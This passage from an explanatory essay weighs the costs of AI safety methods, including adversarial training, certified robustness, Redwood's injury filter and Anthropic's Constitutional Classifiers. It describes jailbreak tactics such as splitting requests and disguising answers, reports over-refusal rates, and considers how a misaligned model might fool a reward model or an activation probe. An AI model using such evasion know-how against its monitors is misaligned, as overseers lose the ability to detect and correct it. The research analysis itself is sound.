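After ordinary post-training, the models scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests than a model without the added documents. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The team did not repeat the training runs, so some of the difference in capability may be chance. The models are also far smaller than frontier systems.

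### A geometric account

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why safety training harms some capabilities more than others. A language model represents each input as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another, and that training can move the model's representations only a limited distance. The capability directions span a subspace. If we draw an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction, the tax rate τ is the squared length of its projection, or shadow, on this subspace. τ is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to every capability direction and 1 if it lies entirely inside the subspace.

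In two dimensions, let capability point east and safety point 30 degrees west of north. The safety arrow's projection onto the east–west line has length 0.5, so τ is 0.25. If training moves the model one unit along the safety arrow, the model gains one unit of safety and loses half a unit of capability. If training moves it one unit due north instead, it gains about 0.87 units of safety (the square root of 1 − τ) and loses no capability. The developer can avoid the entire capability loss by giving up 13 percent of the safety gain. Gradient projection does something similar with the model's parameters.

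If safety instead points 30 degrees east of north, the tax rate is still 0.25, because squaring removes the sign, but a move along the safety arrow now adds half a unit of capability. So τ measures how closely safety and capability are connected, not whether one harms the other. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but this is true only if the two directions are opposite.

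The theory also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Some capabilities overlap with safety only because the model must fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, they add about 2.4 percent to τ, and doubling the dimensions would halve this. The reduction disappears if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions. Other overlaps are part of the task itself. For example, persuading and manipulating readers take many of the same skills, so Young does not expect larger models to separate the two. Young proposes experiments to test these predictions but does not run them, and does not count the theory's agreement with earlier results as evidence for it.

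### The case for a negative tax

Alignment might make a system more competitive if safety and capability can improve together. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this has already happened with RLHF. All the leading laboratories use it because they need it to compete, including some that seem to care little about alignment. The essay also quotes Anthropic researchers who found in 2022 that preference training improved large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some capability. Size alone does not prevent these losses, though, since the reasoning models that lost accuracy in Huang's experiments had 32 billion parameters.

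One commenter objected that RLHF rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together. Models trained only for helpfulness would probably be no less capable, so training for harmlessness still makes them less useful, at least when they refuse requests. Another commenter correctly replied that RLHF changes far more than refusals, but the results for InstructGPT support the objection. When users asked it for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's, and its popularity came largely from following instructions, including harmful ones. Leike also noted in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the favourable comparisons with GPT-3 leave out content restrictions, which may add a separate alignment tax.

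Another commenter argued that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while a safe transformative AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one, and the person who replied agreed. A developer in a race can adopt the useful part of alignment work and skip the rest.

The case for a negative tax is therefore convincing for qualities that customers can see, such as clear answers and attention to instructions, but much weaker for a guarantee about rare behaviour. If two models differ on only one prompt in a million, a customer who sends 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing any difference. That customer has little reason to pay more for the safer model.

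### Why the success does not carry over

The adoption of RLHF is weak evidence of how much competitiveness developers would give up for robustness, because for most uses the method gave them a better product. In the race models, a team would adopt such a method no matter how many rivals it had. RLHF may even make developers less willing to adopt robust methods, because the alternative is now a useful assistant that usually behaves well.

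RLHF is cheap partly because it doesn't try to provide a worst-case guarantee. It raises the average score on a sample of prompts and does not search for the prompt with the worst answer. The scores are also imperfect. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and most comparisons had a single rater. Even perfect raters would judge only the answers they saw, so they would give the same scores to a model with the intended goals and to one that behaves well only to get good ratings.

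Even human-designed attacks often succeed against preference-trained models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. It succeeded 82 percent of the time against the original Qwen model and 54 percent of the time against the version trained with direct preference optimization. Projection reduced this to 24 percent, a large improvement on average, but an attacker who can try many requests can still succeed. They warn that their method does not guarantee robustness to all attacks. These figures also measure only the threat from outside attackers, not from the model itself.

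The low tax does not carry over to safety against adversaries either. Young's theory describes the average effect of training across many inputs, but the effect varies by input, and an adversary can choose one on which training gives little protection. Young expects this kind of safety to carry a higher tax, and image classifiers lose accuracy in adversarial training, which supports that expectation.

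## Adversarial training and certified robustness

In 2018 Christiano described three routes to good behaviour on the rare inputs that preference training misses.

- In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developer trains the model on them.
- In verification, the developer looks for a proof that no input makes the model behave badly.
- In interpretability work, which Christiano called transparency, researchers examine the model's internal computations to learn under what conditions it would fail.

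All three approaches face serious obstacles. Christiano illustrated the problem with adversarial training by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 23 failures and ten years only 27, while a deployed system might run into many more. Verification needs an exact definition of bad behaviour, and proofs become harder as models grow. Interpretability requires people to understand a system that may be smarter than they are. If a developer also retrains the model whenever interpretability tools reveal a danger, the remaining dangers may be those the tools miss. Christiano thought the approaches could support one another, especially if the overseer were much smarter than the model. He hoped to build such an overseer by letting a trusted AI system consult copies of itself.

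People also disagreed about the likely overhead of worst-case guarantees. One critic expected a guarantee to need orders of magnitude more checks than training does, and the ratio to be worse in more complex environments. Christiano replied that the overhead might be small if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task uses most of the model's capacity. Most measurements of this overhead come from image classifiers, where both the attack and the correct answer are easy to define.

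### How adversarial training works

Changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the defence as a minimization problem with a maximization problem inside it:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the image. The loss L is higher the worse the model's answer is. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as any change of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels in each pixel. Training repeats four steps:

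1. Take a batch of training images and change each one slightly at random.
2. Calculate how each pixel affects the loss, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it.
3. Bring any pixel that has passed the limit back to the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often ten times.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

The first three steps approximate the inner maximum, and the fourth works on the outer minimum. If the loss is low for every change in S, no permitted attack can fool the model. However, the attack finds a bad change that may not be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and reached similar losses each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 46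 percent of the images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

### What a certificate promises

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that many defences that looked sound later failed against stronger attacks. Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving that no attack of a given size can succeed. In randomized smoothing, the developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label.

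Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the share of noisy copies that receive the top label and p₂ the share that receive the second. No change of length less than R can then alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.64 when the shares are 90 and 10 percent, and 1.16 when they are 99 and 1 percent. The proof works for any classifier because a change that is small compared with the noise barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

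The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with full brightness set to 1. With a length of 0.5, an attacker can change one pixel by half the full range, or 1,000 pixels by about 4 of the 255 levels each. The certificate means that the label will stay the same, which is useful only if the label was right. It holds with very high probability rather than certainty, because the developer estimates the shares from a sample.

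*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) improved on plain smoothing by cleaning each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures, to remove the noise 40 times with different random seeds, then takes a vote among the classifier's 40 labels. The table shows the share of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that each method labelled correctly with a certificate, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

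| Length of change | Smoothing alone, 2019 | With denoising and voting, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 77.8% (84.0%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 67.0% (80.2%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 42.2% (67.8%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 25.8% (67.8%) |

The classifier inside the 2022 system reached 88.6 percent without protection, so even the smallest certificate cost 4.6 points of ordinary accuracy. The best unprotected model of the time reached 91.0 percent, according to the research nonprofit FAR.AI in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay also notes that unprotected models had passed 84 percent in 2018. By that measure the protected system was four years behind, whereas leads at the AI frontier now last weeks or months. (The essay gives the length of the permitted change as 0.5/255, but the experiment used 0.5.)

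Running the system also took a lot of computation. Each noisy copy of an image needed 40 cleanings, each taking ten steps of the diffusion model, and 40 runs of the classifier. Smoothing needs many noisy copies of every image. Xiao and colleagues name this running time as the method's main limitation.

### Why robustness can reduce accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proves that the two goals conflict in a simplified example. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has the same sign as the label 95 percent of the time. Many weak features each equal the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but their average has the right sign more than 99 percent of the time.

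If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, the strong feature keeps its sign because it is either +1 or −1. But the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as if they came from the opposite class, so a classifier that uses their average is wrong more than 99 percent of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without an attack.

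No classifier can be both very accurate and robust here. Without an attack, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5 percent of cases and is wrong in all of them. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy errs in at most 1 percent of cases, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these contradictions. Under attack, the features contradict each other in 95 percent of cases, and the strong one is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these contradictions from those that occur without an attack, so it still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent. For a classifier with 96 percent accuracy without an attack, the limit is 76 percent.

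More training data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness in this example, because the conflict lies in the task itself. But the example assumes that no available feature is both highly reliable and hard to manipulate, and real tasks may have such features. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the common view that people are both accurate and robust when they recognize images. They also found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training data is scarce. Their theorem shows that making a model robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy, but it does not establish how large the loss is for a given task.

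### The tax in 186 image classifiers

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The newest robust classifiers date from 2024. The table shows averages for four tests, which differ in the images used and in how the attacker may change them. The last two columns give the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Loss against similar architecture | Loss against best ordinary model |
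|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit per pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total length | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, limit per pixel | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, limit per pixel | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison with a similar architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, although Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half the models. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The comparison with the best ordinary model is closer to Christiano's unaligned benchmark and gives a larger tax, partly because robustness researchers tend to use weaker architectures. When customers can choose any rival's product, the whole gap affects competitiveness, including the part that doesn't come from the training method.

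The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time but not closed. In the most recent year of data for each benchmark, the average robust model was still more than 6 percentage points behind the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 points behind on ImageNet.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison labels 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly and 75.3 percent of attacked ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) divides the error under attack into natural error and boundary error. For this model, natural error is the 6.4 percent of images it mislabels even without an attack, and boundary error is the further 18.3 percent it labels correctly until an attacker changes them slightly. So a developer who adopts the best available defence loses about 6 points of accuracy on unaltered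 images compared with the best ordinary model, and the defended model still mislabels about a quarter of attacked images.

### What more computation buys

Adversarial training also takes more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. At that ratio, robustness takes up eight ninths of the training computation at every scale, so adversarial training does not meet Christiano's criterion that this share should shrink.

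The multiplier adds less to total computation if developers use adversarial training only in a late stage. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 1.6 percent as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. If it had used nine times as much, the total would have risen by about 13 percent. This is only an illustration, since the factor of nine comes from images and nobody has shown that adversarial training at such a late stage is enough.

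Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial images. Larger models and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The team used the formula to choose efficient combinations of model size and data. Its best model reached 74 percent accuracy under attack, 3 points above the previous record. This took 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

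According to the formula, accuracy under attack levels off near 90 percent even with perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record model used. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Scale therefore improves robustness, but no developer could supply the compute these techniques would need to match people. The plateau is partly due to a flaw in the test. In a small study, people also scored about 90 percent, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original labels.

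### Redwood's injury filter

Attackers of a language model can type anything, not just make small changes to an input, and often only a person can judge whether the result is harmful. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tested adversarial training under these conditions in 2022. Their system read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, in which no character was supposed to be injured. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters blocked those that seemed to contain an injury. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers later applied the same basic idea to deployed chatbots.

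The classifier first learned from about 166,000 labelled examples of fan fiction. Three rounds of attacks then supplied harder ones:

1. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss, which added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. This added 4,904.

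The team set a very cautious threshold, blocking any sentence with an estimated chance of describing an injury above about 0.2 percent. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but quality hardly suffered because the generator could produce another sentence. Filtered text won 49.4 percent of comparisons with unfiltered text, counting ties as half a win, where 50 percent would mean equal quality.

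However, the retries require extra computation. The filter rejected 50 to 60 percent of proposals, so each accepted sentence took 2 to 2.5 attempts on average, which is a performance tax of 100 to 150 percent by Leike's definition. The team initially suggested that training the generator further, with the classifier built into it, could reduce the extra computation to about 0.1 percent, but later said that it no longer fully stood by this reasoning.

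Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. The average rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, although the last figure is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 31 to 67). On ordinary story text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries before and after the training, which did not measurably reduce performance on such text or make failures rarer.

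The team had hoped to build a filter with no failures anyone could find, but did not claim to have done so. After publication, one member using the tool took only about 40 minutes to describe a character's violent death in a sentence that the filter let through. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline, so the classifier had rarely trained on failures this obvious. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to detect the contractors' tricks instead of injuries. The team later considered its first announcement too positive, but did not conclude that the method cannot work, because the team had used small models and few rounds of attack.

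A doubling is also a small obstacle for a strong adversary. Ten more doublings would raise the 26 minutes to about 440 hours of work, which twenty copies of an AI system working at human speed could do in a day.

### The attack on KataGo

Systems that are better than people at their task can still have these weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that researchers at FAR.AI trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary beat a superhuman version of the program in 97 percent of games. The attack also worked on two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Researchers at DeepMind separately found a way to beat their own copy of AlphaZero.

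More search made the attack on KataGo harder, but it still worked when KataGo used 10 million search steps, far more than it needs for superhuman play. Go ought to favour the defender, because the whole purpose of training is to resist an opponent who is trying to win. KataGo also searches through possible continuations before it moves, which should expose many mistakes. But it has known trouble with positions that require careful counting, so a very high average level of play can coexist with basic weaknesses. An adversary needs to find only one of them, which helps explain why it can succeed with about a seventh of the computation.

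### Whether the most capable systems are the least robust

FAR.AI suggests that the most capable AI systems at any time may be especially vulnerable, because accuracy and robustness seem to conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) offers some support, finding that among 18 ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones were generally less robust.

But other evidence suggests that capability and robustness can improve together. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to resist attacks than to label ordinary images, so larger models have an advantage if developers train them for robustness. In Bunzel's comparison, the ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9 percent accuracy on unaltered images, against 73.1 percent for all robust models, and the other tests show the same pattern. FAR.AI itself concedes that greater capability often improves robustness,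 citing pretraining for image classifiers as an example.

These findings are compatible because they compare different groups of models. Among models whose developers try to make them robust, the more capable ones tend to be more robust. But a developer who spends the same resources on capability alone will get a more capable and less robust model. If such developers lead the race, the most capable system will be less robust than it could be, even if scale makes every generation more robust than the last. FAR.AI's claim is therefore more convincing as a prediction about competition than as a law about capable systems.

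### Protection against the AI system itself

The attackers in these experiments were people, or programs that people built to find weaknesses. FAR.AI's larger concern is that many alignment methods use one AI system to train or check another, and the second may learn to exploit the first. FAR.AI considers this risk high for RLHF, where the model may learn to give answers that fool the reward model. It considers the risk lower for tools that only inspect a finished model and for imitation learning, which gives the model little reason to fool anyone but reaches only about human level.

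The essay counts robustness as solved if nobody can exploit AI systems in practice to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remain. Even by this modest standard, its subjective estimates from 2023 are a 20 percent chance of a solution before AI transforms society, 45 percent afterwards and 35 percent never. FAR.AI prefers research on alignment methods that still work when some of their components are vulnerable.

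Redwood's filter missed injuries because it misunderstood the text, which is a benign failure in Christiano's terms. A hostile AI system with goals of its own might instead understand the rule perfectly and break it only in a situation that testers had failed to create. Certificates do not address this danger either, because they only rule out failures caused by small changes to an input. Proving that a system will never act against its users would first require a precise definition of such an act. Proposals for formally verified AI systems face the same problem.

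A developer that accepts the robustness tax currently gets partial protection against known kinds of attack and no guarantee against a superhuman adversary. This makes the tax harder to accept in a race. In the earlier example with four teams, e = 1 and a less robust method that is 90 percent safe, teams would give up about 3 percent of the capability range for complete safety. If the robust method is only 95 percent safe, they would give up about 1.4 percent.

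## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic places around its Claude models to stop users from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. They work like Redwood's injury filter, but they run in a commercial product. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the filters needed 23.7 percent more computation than the model alone. In January 2026, it reported that a new version needed only about 1 percent more than the model alone.

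### The first system

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for most forbidden questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, concentrate on universal jailbreaks because an amateur would need many detailed answers to build such a weapon and couldn't tell which of them were wrong. Their method has four steps:

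1. The developer writes a list of rules, the constitution, that names forbidden and permitted topics. Buying restricted chemicals is forbidden, for example, while school chemistry is permitted.
2. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers on all these topics. Other programs translate them, reword them and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Two language models learn from these examples. One classifies the user's prompt and the other classifies the answer.
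4. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

Anthropic tested two versions of the classifiers in different ways. For the prototype, it offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

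The second version used smaller classifiers and more examples of permitted topics, and covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. These moderate increases were measured on the second version, but the long human test was run on the first.

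In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### What the 23.7 percent includes

The figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's list prices. In a sample of real traffic, the average request had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Sharma and colleagues calculated that running the two classifiers on these tokens would cost 23.7 percent as much as running the main model. The same classifiers would therefore add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

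A 23.7 percent overhead means that a developer with a fixed number of processors could serve about 19 percent fewer requests. This figure covers only what Leike calls the performance tax. It leaves out the work of building and testing the classifiers, and any delay to a release.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a separate disadvantage. The rise of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, too few to be statistically significant. But over-refusal is much more common for some customers. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26 percent of those in a much harder science test. Claude itself refused 3.6 percent of chemistry questions from real users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. A research chemist therefore has far more reason than the average user to switch to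 a rival without such classifiers.

Over-refusal also depends on how much the rules cover. With rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved classifiers refused about 1.74 percent of ordinary traffic. A developer can reduce refusals by raising the threshold, but more attacks then succeed. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes at the same level of robustness, but they need more computation. A developer can also exempt trusted customers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions for organizations that pass a vetting process.

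### How the cost fell

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by looking for weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Others made the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would miss the problem. Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74 percent, one to 49 percent and the other to 32 percent. The large gap between these scores suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce performance less.

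The team then changed the design in three steps. It first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This made disguises easier to detect but increased compute use by half. The second step was a two-stage filter, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10 percent of it to a stronger one. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so the small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging without annoying users.

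In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. While writing an answer, Claude computes intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange is. Training averages this score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier checks the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

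The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' results for each design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computation (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
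| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

### The average cost of a two-stage filter

If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first stage passes on a share p of all exchanges, then

average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose the strong classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The small one uses about a third as much and passes 10 percent of exchanges to the strong one, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, 57 percent less than running the strong classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that compute, and even if it passed on nothing, the average would only fall to 0.33. Savings beyond that had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

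The probe adds little computation because it uses activations Claude has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. With c₁ close to zero and p = 5.5 percent, the average added computation is 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43. The table shows about the same proportional reduction, from 27.8 to 3.5.

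The two-stage filter used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer strong classifier and better software. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the second stage, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts.

The saving also depends on who sends the requests. If most came from attackers or chemists, the first stage would pass on far more of them. With the small classifier as the first stage, the filter would use more compute than the strong classifier alone if p exceeded two thirds.

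In a two-stage filter, the second stage cannot stop an attack that the first one misses. If the first stage flags 98 percent of attacks and the second blocks 95 percent of those, the filter blocks about 93 percent of all attacks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold in their filter low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

The probe comes close to meeting Christiano's criterion that alignment should take a shrinking share of resources. The compute it needs depends on the number and width of the model's layers, which grow more slowly than the total number of parameters. The strong classifier meets the criterion only if it grows more slowly than the model it protects, which is uncertain because Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust.

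### "40 times" and "1 percent"

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which used 50 percent more than the older design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the final system's overhead as roughly 1 percent. If the older design adds 23.7 percent to the model's compute, the exchange classifier adds 35.6 percent, and the final system, at 3.5 percent of the older design's compute, adds 0.8 percent. The reduction from the older design is therefore about 29-fold. Applying the 40-fold reduction to the older design's overhead would give about 0.6 percent, which is too low.

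This calculation is approximate because the older design in the 2026 comparison had a smaller output classifier than the system in the 2025 paper. Anthropic also calculated the 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, but the final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its trial. Sonnet is cheaper to run, so the same strong classifier would add a larger percentage to its cost.

Anthropic's reported 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, compares two different measures. The 0.38 is an increase over the unprotected model in a small sample, while the 0.05 is the share of all requests that the new filter flagged during a month of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073 percent for their own copy of the older design, which makes the drop about 32 percent. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two designs before it. Even so, one refusal in 2,000 requests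 is a very small inconvenience for most customers.

### How well the tests support the claim of robustness

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this system is the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish this. At the older design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, they would still have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the cost fell is much stronger than the evidence that robustness improved, although robustness does not seem to have declined.

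Most of the published tests come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, though it paid outsiders to attack the system. Anthropic says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also examined several versions before deployment and helped find vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, using automated tools and substantial effort.

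In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". The attack succeeded against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Computer Weekly reports that the institute had found a way around every system it tested, but that its experts went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak over several generations of models. The filters make attacks take more time and effort, which is a much weaker result than a guarantee for every input.

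### Why Anthropic accepted the cost

Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore activated the classifiers as a precaution, at first only for biological weapons.

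Under this policy, a safeguard allowed Anthropic to sell its most capable model. A developer has a strong commercial reason to accept a moderate overhead if the alternative is a delayed release. A rival without such a policy can avoid the overhead without delaying its release. The case therefore shows that a developer in a close race accepted a robustness tax under a rule it had set itself, but not that it would have done so without the rule.

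It is also unclear whether Anthropic's overhead was ever 23.7 percent in practice. That estimate was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a filter against chemical weapons. For Opus 4, Anthropic said only that pre-launch tests suggested a "moderate" overhead.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic presented the 2025 system as evidence that strong protection and practical deployment are compatible. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic and some of whom had worked on the first paper, wrote that its overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability of their system". This suggests that an overhead of about a quarter was a real burden even for a developer whose policy favoured accepting it.

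Rivals have worked on similar filters, which reduces Anthropic's competitive disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a topic classifier that needs little compute to decide which exchanges should get a more compute-intensive check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) examines a probe followed by a language model for Google's Gemini. Later adopters also save some development cost when a design is published.

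### Human attackers and the AI system itself

Anthropic states that its safeguards for Opus 4 do not address harms unrelated to these weapons, or jailbreaks that work for only a few questions. This narrow scope is reasonable if the attacker is an amateur who needs help with a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume a 95 percent chance of success per step with an unprotected model, and their assumptions for a protected model imply an average of 77 percent. The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls from about 8 percent to about 2 in a million. They acknowledge that real steps are not independent, but an imperfect filter can still greatly hinder an attacker who needs many answers.

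An AI system that works against its users might need only one successful action, so the same rate of failure would be far more dangerous. The action, such as adding a subtle flaw to a program, might also look like ordinary work. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could also write rules for misaligned behaviour, but such behaviour is much harder to describe and illustrate with examples than forbidden chemistry.

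The probe might also be less reliable if the model itself were the adversary. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate Claude's activations than its output, but this argument is about outsiders, who control only the prompt. An adversarial model would produce the activations that the probe relies on, and the tests with human attackers do not measure whether the probe would still work in that case.

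## Debate and eliciting latent knowledge

Anthropic's filters screen for forbidden chemistry, which experts can recognize. Research on debate and eliciting latent knowledge deals with AI systems whose work people can no longer judge and which may be trying to deceive them. Both research programmes also require a method to add little to the computation that the unaligned system needs and to use very little human labour.

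### How debate narrows a dispute

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. One system defends an answer, another tries to refute it, and a human judge decides who wins. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole answer, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step.

Suppose an AI system checks each of a million expense claims against a company's rules and adds up the allowed amounts. A defender supports the total and a critic disputes it.

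1. The defender states the running total after the first 500,000 claims.
2. The critic accepts or rejects this figure. If the critic rejects it, the dispute moves to the first half. If the critic accepts it but still rejects the final total, the dispute moves to the second half.
3. The debaters repeat this with the disputed half, then with half of that, and so on.
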